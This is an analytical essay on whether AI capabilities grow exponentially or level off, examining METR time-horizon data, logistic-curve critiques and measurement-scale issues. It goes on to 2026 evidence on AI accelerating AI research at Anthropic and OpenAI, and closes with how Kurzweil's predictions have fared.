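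The inflection date also implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore pass through about 100 minutes in early June and level off at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile forecasts of continued exponential growth are. They call such growth plausible and don't claim to have proved that progress is ending. The version for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract states the same aim.

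### Base ability times reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth could look exponential for years and then stop. They treat the base model and its training in reasoning as separate technologies that multiply each other's effects:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

In this formula, base ability and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time, and reasoning ability is zero for models without reasoning training. Fitting the formula to METR's task results puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the first reasoning model came out, and the one for reasoning ability at 6 June 2026. On this account, bigger models and more data drove progress until scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then took over. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

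They support the idea with a theorem about the product of any number of logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, then by a shrinking percentage as the curves flatten one after another. After the last inflection point, it stays within a factor of four of its ceiling.

The reason is that percentage growth rates add when quantities multiply. A logistic curve of the kind in the theorem grows at a rate of about 1 well before its inflection point and about 0 well after it. The product of three such curves grows at a rate of about 3, then 2, then 1, then 0, as they level off one after another. The doubling time rises from 0.23 to 0.35 to 0.69, and then growth stops.

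The theorem therefore predicts doubling times that get longer, whereas METR's have become shorter. The fitted formula avoids this problem because it adds reasoning partway through as an extra factor, which can speed growth up. It resembles Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, except that the chain ends after two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that assuming only two curves produces the plateau. Without another breakthrough, growth under their formula eventually stops.

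### Why the logistic curve scored so well

To compare the curves, Ge and colleagues took the difference between each curve and METR's estimate for each model, squared it, and averaged the squares. The last column below shows the square root of that average, which is in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
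| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The logistic curve's error is less than a tenth of the exponential's, but squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. Suppose a curve puts every horizon at half its measured value. METR's original estimates were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the squared errors are

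GPT-4: 2.7² ≈ 7

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 86.5² ≈ 7,480

The same proportional mistake counts about a thousand times as much for the newer model, so a curve fitted this way can be badly wrong about the early years while adding almost nothing to the total error. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection point on 6 June 2025 can pass through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025. That curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds, which is wrong by a factor of about 50 but adds only about 2 to the mean squared error.

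METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a given percentage counts the same for every model. The two curves were therefore fitted using different measures of error, and the table scores both by the one used for the logistic curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, and that their more complicated formulas have an advantage because they have more adjustable numbers.

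The last row shows how much a curve's error depends on what it was fitted to. When the reasoning term is close to zero, the product of two exponentials becomes METR's single exponential, so the product couldn't have done noticeably worse than METR's curve if Ge and colleagues had fitted every curve to minimise this error. Its error is more than eight times as large because they fitted it to the results of individual tasks and then measured its error in minutes. The table is therefore poor evidence about which kind of growth is occurring.

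### Above the ceiling

New models provide a better test. METR had published an estimate for the first, Claude Opus 4.5, on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the model at 289 minutes on the original tasks, well above a ceiling of 200. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this model alone couldn't rule the ceiling out.

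Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is harder to reconcile with the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the model's horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, more than three times the ceiling. This estimate uses the newer set of 228 tasks, which raised some models' horizons. GPT-5's rose by 55%, the most of any model METR re-estimated. Raising the ceiling by 55% would bring it to only about 5 hours 10 minutes.

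METR also tested how far other reasonable methods would change the estimate for Opus 4.6:

| Change of method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Lowest result from combining such changes | 5 h 9 min |

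Only the most pessimistic combination brings Opus 4.6 down to the raised ceiling, and every result is above the original ceiling. METR warns that its correction for errors in the human times is very uncertain.

Opus 4.6's measured horizon was far above both the logistic curve and METR's original exponential. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 56 minutes in February 2025, it would have reached about three hours a year later, almost exactly the logistic curve's value. The result therefore counts against both a slowdown and a steady seven-month doubling time.

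*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, compares the Wharton curve to the yearly forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*, which repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would level off. It argues that even if exponential growth is certain to end eventually, it need not end when someone analyses it.

### Can the data reveal a ceiling at all?

METR says on its website that it doesn't use a logistic curve because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where progress will level off.

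Three data points are enough to show the problem. For a logistic curve with ceiling L, the reciprocal of the value x falls towards 1/L:

1/x = 1/L + c · e^(−kt)

If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the reciprocals of three horizons measured at equal intervals, then

1/L = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)

METR's original time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes), Grok 4 (109) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173), which were released about four and a half months apart, fit a logistic curve with a ceiling of about 280 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a horizon of 289 minutes. If it is used as the third model instead, no logistic curve fits, because the horizon grew 1.9-fold in the first interval and 2.7-fold in the second, while a logistic curve's growth factor always falls from one equal interval to the next.

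*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a fairer comparison of curves. It fits four curves directly to the results on METR's newer tasks, using the same statistical method for each. One is exponential, two can grow faster than exponentially, and one levels off. All four predict results left out of the fit about equally well, but their forecasts are very different.

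| Shape of growth | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic on a logarithmic axis | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law on a logarithmic axis | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve on a logarithmic axis | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that the full record back to 2019 would probably favour the exponential or something slightly faster. Moss then added the older models, and the four curves still fit about equally well. The power law could have shown growth slower or faster than exponential, and the best fit was faster, so the data gave no sign of a slowdown. But the data couldn't rule out an S-curve that had yet to flatten. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves can't rule one out either, because none of the eight had a ceiling.

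Results on other tasks make a midpoint in June 2025 look unlikely. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons on WeirdML, the set of machine-learning problems that Epoch AI also used. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. The Wharton curve begins to flatten in June 2025, but the WeirdML horizon kept doubling at the same rate over the next eight months, rising from 11.8 hours to 37.7.

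### Does growth depend on new breakthroughs?

The single logistic curve failed, but that doesn't refute the idea behind the product formula. If reasoning revived progress, continued growth may depend on a comparable advance arriving before the gains from reasoning run out. METR's exponential describes past progress without explaining it, so extending the line assumes that whatever sustained the growth will continue.

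Nobody knows how often such breakthroughs arrive. The clearest candidates are the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, and two events are too few to estimate a rate. Ge and colleagues reasonably leave this question to people who know the technology, so we can't use their mathematics to predict whether a plateau is coming.

They projected that progress would level off soon after July 2026. In its November update, METR found some capabilities still improving exponentially, which counts against that timing. This evidence isn't decisive, since only a few months had passed and METR had changed many of the tasks.

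The idea is also hard to test unless its supporters say in advance what counts as a breakthrough. If progress continues through many small improvements in training, one person could call it a third technology, and another could say reasoning had a higher ceiling than expected. The formula could fit almost any history if it had enough components, and Ge and colleagues note that one could divide base ability and reasoning further, into data, training methods and model design.

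### A straight line and an exponential from the same models

A more basic objection is that the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale of its vertical axis. Each one-point increase in earthquake magnitude means about 32 times as much energy released, so a steady rise in magnitude is an exponential rise in energy. Both descriptions are correct, and seismologists can choose between them because energy is a physical quantity with its own unit.

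AI capability has no fixed unit. Test scores can rank models, but stretching some parts of the score axis more than others can turn a straight line into an exponential, or the reverse, without changing the ranking. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes an early version of this argument and expresses doubt that combining many benchmarks into one number would solve the problem.

For example, critics plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed and found that the share rose by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. METR's tasks run from seconds to many hours, and their lengths are spread across a logarithmic scale, so each extra batch of tasks that a model solves tends to multiply its horizon.

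At the pace METR measured for models since 2023, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year. The table shows a year of progress at that pace on four scales. In the second row, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by 1.5, which holds if every model's success rate falls with task length as Claude Opus 4.5's does.

| Scale | Change in one year | Shape |
|---|---|---|
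| 50% time horizon | 6.9-fold | Exponential |
| Odds of success on a given task | about 3-fold | Exponential |
| Share of METR's tasks completed | about 17 points | Linear, until it nears 100% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points | Linear |

Nguyen and Fithian found a similar relationship with a more careful method. Their statistical model gives each AI an ability score, then converts that score into human time. The scores, once rescaled, matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Ability on this scale has therefore risen in roughly a straight line wherever the horizon has risen exponentially.

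Some critics conclude that the exponential reflects how people work more than how AI improves. Studies of human test-takers often find that completion times multiply as questions get harder:

ln(time) = difficulty − ability

If this holds for METR's tasks and the difficulty models can handle rises linearly, the models' horizons will grow exponentially.

One reply is that the work in a task often multiplies with each level of difficulty, because a large programming job consists of several smaller jobs, each made up of still smaller ones. If a task at each level contains three tasks from the level below, a model that climbs one level a year can complete tasks with three times as much work in them each year. On this view, the time a task takes a person measures something real, and the difficulty level is the logarithm of that time. The right scale then depends on whether we want to know how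 much work a model can do or how clever it is.

### Was one update bigger than everything before it?

The scale objection has most force against people who treat time horizons as capability itself. METR's corrected estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so the gain was

719 − 293 = 426 minutes

This gain is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon of 293 minutes. If every minute of horizon represented the same amount of capability, a single update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research, which hardly anyone who used the two models would say.

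The comparison is much less strange on a logarithmic scale. The horizon doubled about 6.2 times from GPT-4, at 4 minutes, to Opus 4.5, and about 1.3 times from Opus 4.5 to the newer model. The newer model's estimate is also very uncertain. Its horizon on the private tasks alone was 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the gain about 140 minutes, less than half the earlier gain.

But the absurdity in the example comes from assuming that capability is proportional to the horizon. The example doesn't show that exponential growth in horizons is an illusion. Anything that grows exponentially adds more in its latest doubling than in all the earlier ones together. When engineers double the number of transistors on a chip, they add as many as the previous chip had, and nobody finds this absurd, because transistors can be counted.

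METR doesn't make that assumption. Thomas Kwa, a main author on its original study, writes in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate. An agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its failures are more complicated and take a person longer to fix. Kwa adds that horizons for tasks that require using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. He still stands by the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, arguing that the horizons span several orders of magnitude, so the rate can be estimated even though each horizon is imprecise.

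Nguyen and Fithian raise a related problem for the future. The longest tasks in METR's set take people about 30 hours. Even if human time tracks difficulty fairly well up to that point, it may not for tasks that take weeks. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than three-day tasks, the horizon could rise sharply after a small improvement. It could also stall while models keep getting better, if month-long tasks are far more difficult.

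### Did the tests cause the speed-up?

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both show progress accelerating around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The same change in testing may have affected both measures, so their agreement may be weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

METR's set joins 66 very short tasks, most of which take a person less than a minute, to much longer ones. Longer tasks can separate models more sharply because an agent has to get many steps right. Suppose the success rate for each step rises from 90% to 95%. On a task with one step, the score rises by five points. On a task with 20 steps that must all succeed, it rises from

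0.90²⁰ ≈ 12% to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

METR fits one curve per model across short and long tasks together. If the short tasks distinguish less clearly between weaker and stronger models than the long tasks do, steady progress could seem to speed up as models begin to complete the long ones.

Something similar could affect Epoch AI's index. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. Reasoning models are especially good at this kind of test. So the index may have started to rise faster partly because models improved and partly because researchers began to test what reasoning models do best.

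Some evidence supports this explanation. WeirdML, a single benchmark that uses the same kind of test throughout, shows no acceleration. In an experiment with Opus 4.6, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved. The short tasks had been making the fitted curve too shallow, as one would expect if short and long tasks follow different curves.

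The timing fits this explanation less well. METR's short and long tasks join at around one minute, and GPT-4 had passed that point by March 2023 with a horizon of four minutes, so the join should have mattered most before 2024. METR's doubling time also falls from 131 days for models since 2023 to 89 days for models since 2024, and nearly all of those models were already past the join. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes makes the later growth look even faster. However, their statistical model assumes that all tasks separate AIs equally sharply, so it doesn't test this explanation directly.

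Errors in the human times for long tasks could also exaggerate the speed-up. METR has no human timings for most of these tasks, and the economist Tom Cunningham pointed out that a systematic mistake in their estimated times would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR's correction for random errors cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% but hardly changes those of models before Opus 4.5. The correction would lengthen the average doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 from about 4.6 months to 5.1, so random errors of that size would explain only a small part of the speed-up.

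Scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release would test whether new benchmarks caused the acceleration in Epoch AI's index. If the acceleration disappeared, new benchmarks would be the likely cause. That would weaken the case for acceleration but not the case for fast exponential growth, because the time horizon on WeirdML has doubled about every five months since 2023.

### Measuring progress in money

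*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends measuring how much people use AI, what they will pay for it and how it affects the economy. These measures lag behind the technology and are harder to collect, but they have units, such as dollars, that can be compared across tasks as different as writing a program and translating a contract.

Money measures value to customers, though, and that can move differently from capability. By Altman's estimate, the price of using AI of a given level falls about tenfold a year. If customers responded by using five times as much of it, their spending would be

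5 × 0.1 = 0.5

or half of what it was, although they were getting five times as much work from it. In the other direction, revenue could grow for years after models stopped improving, as more businesses learned to use them.

The price of a task is also a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Better-paid jobs presumably take longer, and Kwa says he doesn't know why price didn't predict success.

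Some questions about AI progress don't need a scale with equal units. A plateau would be visible on any scale, because a model that does no better than its predecessor in minutes also does no better in percentage points. The year in which a machine first passes a particular test, as in Kurzweil's prediction for 2029, is also the same on every scale. But the inflection point that Ge and colleagues found, on 6 June 2025, exists only if one counts in minutes, because a logistic curve on a logarithmic axis bends downwards from the start and has no inflection point.

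## Is AI speeding up AI research?

The feedback loop behind Kurzweil's law may now be getting much shorter in AI, because companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next models. Until 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much this helped. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic that drew on the company's internal data, and OpenAI published new measurements of its own.

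### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews.

The main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this amounts to about two years of progress at the old pace in a single year. METR judges overall that the pace in October 2026 is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure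 were 1.3 or 3 times.

A 1.9-fold increase in pace would shorten the time horizon's doubling time from 130 days to about 68, under the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's index isn't the same as Epoch AI's.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). One reason for the drop may be that Anthropic started behind the leaders. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, says that much of its acceleration in the public record came from catching up. A company that is catching up can double its pace while the frontier moves only a little faster.

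Other companies' figures show less acceleration. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen only 17% faster than the public index from Epoch AI. Even that difference may not be real, since *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models score higher on its own version than on the original.

But public models lag behind what the companies have built. METR's estimate includes three models that Anthropic hadn't released, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration without the newest models. thezvi thinks that a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace could explain the public scores alone, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

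METR lists reasons why the 1.9 figure could be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR was free to state its broad conclusions and to disclose when they depended on redacted material.

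Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it's "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

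The redactions weaken METR's explanation more than its measurement. Anyone can compare the scores of Anthropic's released models with the trend, and add the newer models if they are released, but nobody outside the two organisations can check why the scores rose faster. METR says researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence.

METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR thinks the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

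### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken as a share of the extra pace, this splits the 1.9 into

1.9 = 1 (the old pace) + 0.72 (AI) + 0.18 (other causes)

If the same share applied to the 1.4-fold figure, AI would add only 32% to the old pace. That would still be a large effect, but less than half the other estimate.

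METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster than before, which rules out the most obvious rival explanation but not all of them. Companies also use computing power for experiments, and new methods can produce sudden gains. Capability growth had already sped up in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and AI could do little research by itself. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the recent acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

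Anthropic's staff put the effect of AI much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence. People answered without much thought, and speeding up individual researchers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

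Counts of finished code are more objective but need more interpretation. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled the output of a typical researcher. To see how eightfold can become twofold, take a standard economic model in which coding has a weight of one third in research and everything else stays the same:

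8^(1/3) = 2

A larger weight gives a larger gain. The argument assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful when agents can produce code with almost no effort from the person asking. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

OpenAI has also seen an acceleration, but explains it differently. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks how well the company's models predict text they haven't seen. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and had reached about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began producing major results in mathematics. The improvement sped up sharply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the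 design of the newest models.

The curve may be misleading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that Toby Ord suspects its shape is an artefact of measurement, and mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. Log-perplexity also leaves out training in reasoning, so Pachocki's explanation may not apply to the gains METR measured. Still, Pachocki has seen the unpublished evidence, and his explanation means that faster progress at a company full of AI agents isn't enough to show that the agents caused it.

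### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about what its agents do. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI released on 18 November 2026, estimates how often the agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

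The averages hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Task | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Agents do well at watching a process or finding an answer, and worse at building things that other people will depend on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that people often have to correct work that looked finished. People also still largely choose what to study. Researchers working on later training and on safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pre-training researchers had worked out solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested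 important ideas.

Usage has grown much faster than success. The agents' daily work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, and by October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure input, while OpenAI's count of experiments is closer to research output. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The researchers also had more computing power by then, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents.

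OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' progress if staff now delegate harder tasks of the same length, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do?

Naam uses these data to argue that METR's time horizon is badly misleading about real work. At an 80% success rate, agents handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These figures differ from the benchmark trend by factors of 33 and 41, respectively, but both factors depend on converting capability scores into horizons. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

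OpenAI's two published success rates for each month are enough for a rough check. The table comes from fitting the same kind of curve that METR uses to these rates, with each range of task lengths represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
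| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Naam is right that the 80% horizon has hardly moved. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to the 4.3 months (131 days) that METR measured for models since 2023. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. Each month's estimates come from only two data points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond them, so only the broad contrast between the two horizons is informative.

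Real work also includes requests that nobody could complete as written, and tools that fail. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must complete 89% of the possible ones, which doubles the odds of success it needs from 4:1 to 8:1. If each doubling of task length divides the odds by 1.5, as it does for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of 3.3, but the 50% horizon by only 1.5. Naam adjusts for unclear tasks and faulty tools and says the uncertainty doesn't change the conclusions much, though the size of the adjustment is still a guess.

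The two sources don't measure human time the same way either. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold correction would reduce the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, or about seven months of progress at METR's pace. The comparison also sets real data against a converted horizon of almost nine hours. On the METR chart that Naam cites, the longest 80% horizon is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure.

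Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a ten-hour horizon as the ability to do ten hours of real research. It is much weaker evidence against exponential improvement, because the measured trend depends so much on the success rate required. A 50% success rate may be good enough for work that a person can easily check, but even 80% would be too low for long chains of tasks that nobody checks.

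### A faster pace is not yet an accelerating one

If AI has doubled the speed of research once, capability will rise along a steeper but still straight line. Kurzweil's feedback loop also requires the faster progress to produce better research tools, which then raise the speed again.

The table sets the pace before October 2025 at 1 and gives results for two ways it could have averaged 1.9 over the year since. The first column assumes that the pace jumped to 1.9 and stayed there, and the second that it has risen steadily.

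| | One jump | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|
| Average, year to October 2026 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pace in October 2026 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Average, year to October 2027 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

METR estimates the pace in October 2026 at about 2, which is closer to the first case, but its range of 1.3 to 3 includes both. METR also thinks that AI's contribution has grown over the year, which favours the second. By October 2027 the two cases should differ enough to tell apart, even with measurements this noisy.

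A better test of whether AI is speeding up AI research would score all the leading companies' models, including unreleased ones, on a fixed set of tasks and check whether equal gains take less and less time. More scores from Anthropic alone wouldn't be enough, because faster gains there might only mean it had caught up with its rivals. The companies would also have to report how much computing power went into experiments and training, since faster growth in either could speed up the gains. To measure AI's contribution, a company could give some teams older agents for a few months and compare their results with other teams' results, which would be expensive but more informative than another staff poll.

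### Three links in the loop

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable AI. The question is whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating when computing power stays fixed.

The model of research productivity from earlier turns this into a condition. Let a doubling of AI's efficiency multiply the available research labour by 2^s. If the same chips just run twice as many copies, s is 1, and if the copies are also better researchers, s is higher. Let w be the weight of labour in research effort, with computing power for experiments making up the rest, and let r be the returns to research. With fixed computing power, progress accelerates if

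s × w × r > 1

Suppose r is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, and w is 0.5. If s is 1, the product is 0.6 and the acceleration fades. If s is 2, the product is 1.2 and each advance comes faster than the last.

Davidson thinks the new evidence bears mostly on s. A moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in useful research labour, so the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed. He also raises his estimate of r slightly, because some recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, which suggests that a given effort achieves more than he had thought.

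On the link between labour and total effort, he argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Anthropic's research labour grew much faster while its computing power kept growing at the same rate, and progress still accelerated. This argument holds only if labour caused the acceleration. If a better training method caused most of it, the episode provides little evidence about w, though it would then provide more about r.

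Davidson therefore considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He says that continued acceleration "could go either way". Even without it, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

### Waiting for experiments

The main argument for a bottleneck is that experiments have to wait for a limited stock of chips. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI sees computing power as a possible constraint, which could matter more as others ease, and that OpenAI also expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time.

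As in Thorstad's example of the computer program, steps that AI can't speed up limit how much the whole process can accelerate. If the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic comes entirely from AI's help with the other steps, the limit implied by that figure depends on how much AI sped up those steps.

| Speed-up of the work AI can help with | Share that can't be shortened | Highest possible overall speed-up |
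|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 29% | 3.5-fold |
| 12-fold | 48% | 2.1-fold |

The more AI has already helped individual researchers, the closer Anthropic must be to its limit. If the twelvefold figure from the staff poll is right, little further acceleration is likely unless AI also shortens the waiting, though there is more room for acceleration if that figure is too high, as METR suspects. In practice, the share of time spent waiting can shrink, because better researchers may choose smaller experiments or stop failing ones early.

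OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff gives another rough indication. It asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If both losses would hurt equally, then in a standard model in which the weights of labour and computing power sum to 1,

0.6^w = 0.7^(1 − w)

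which gives w ≈ 0.41. Computing power therefore has a somewhat larger weight than labour. The same answers imply that the agents raise a team's output by only about 23%, a long way from twelvefold. Both results lean heavily on medians from two hypothetical questions, and staff might answer differently about a loss that lasted for years. But with w at 0.41 and r at 1.2, continuing acceleration would require an s of at least 2, so a doubling of AI's efficiency would have to provide more than four times as much research labour.

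METR looked directly for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would significantly hold back progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. This may be the most important finding in the assessment, because so much of the debate about fast AI progress is about these limits. It is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR isn't confident in the finding, having changed its mind several times as new information came in.

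If many of the best algorithms pay off only in larger training runs, as the transformer did, automated researchers could also run short of such gains later, once the runs stop growing. Epoch AI considers this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and sees plausible ways for AI researchers to get around the problem. Anthropic's experience can't settle whether this limit exists, because its computing power was still growing quickly throughout the year METR studied.

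## How have Kurzweil's dated predictions turned out?

If AI is already speeding up AI research, Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI could be right, or even too late. This is his most famous forecast, but *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains hundreds of others. The book describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, so its forecasts for 2009 and 2019 can now be checked.

### 86%, 42% or 30%?

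In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Counting the 12 as successes gives 86%. Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists, says people often repeat that figure.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, listed 172 predictions for 2009 from the same book and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he reports that their ratings were almost evenly split between true and false. A second group, which a colleague recruited through another website, gave harsher ratings.

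Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 34 assessors made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. More than half of the judgements were "false", the lowest rating on the scale.

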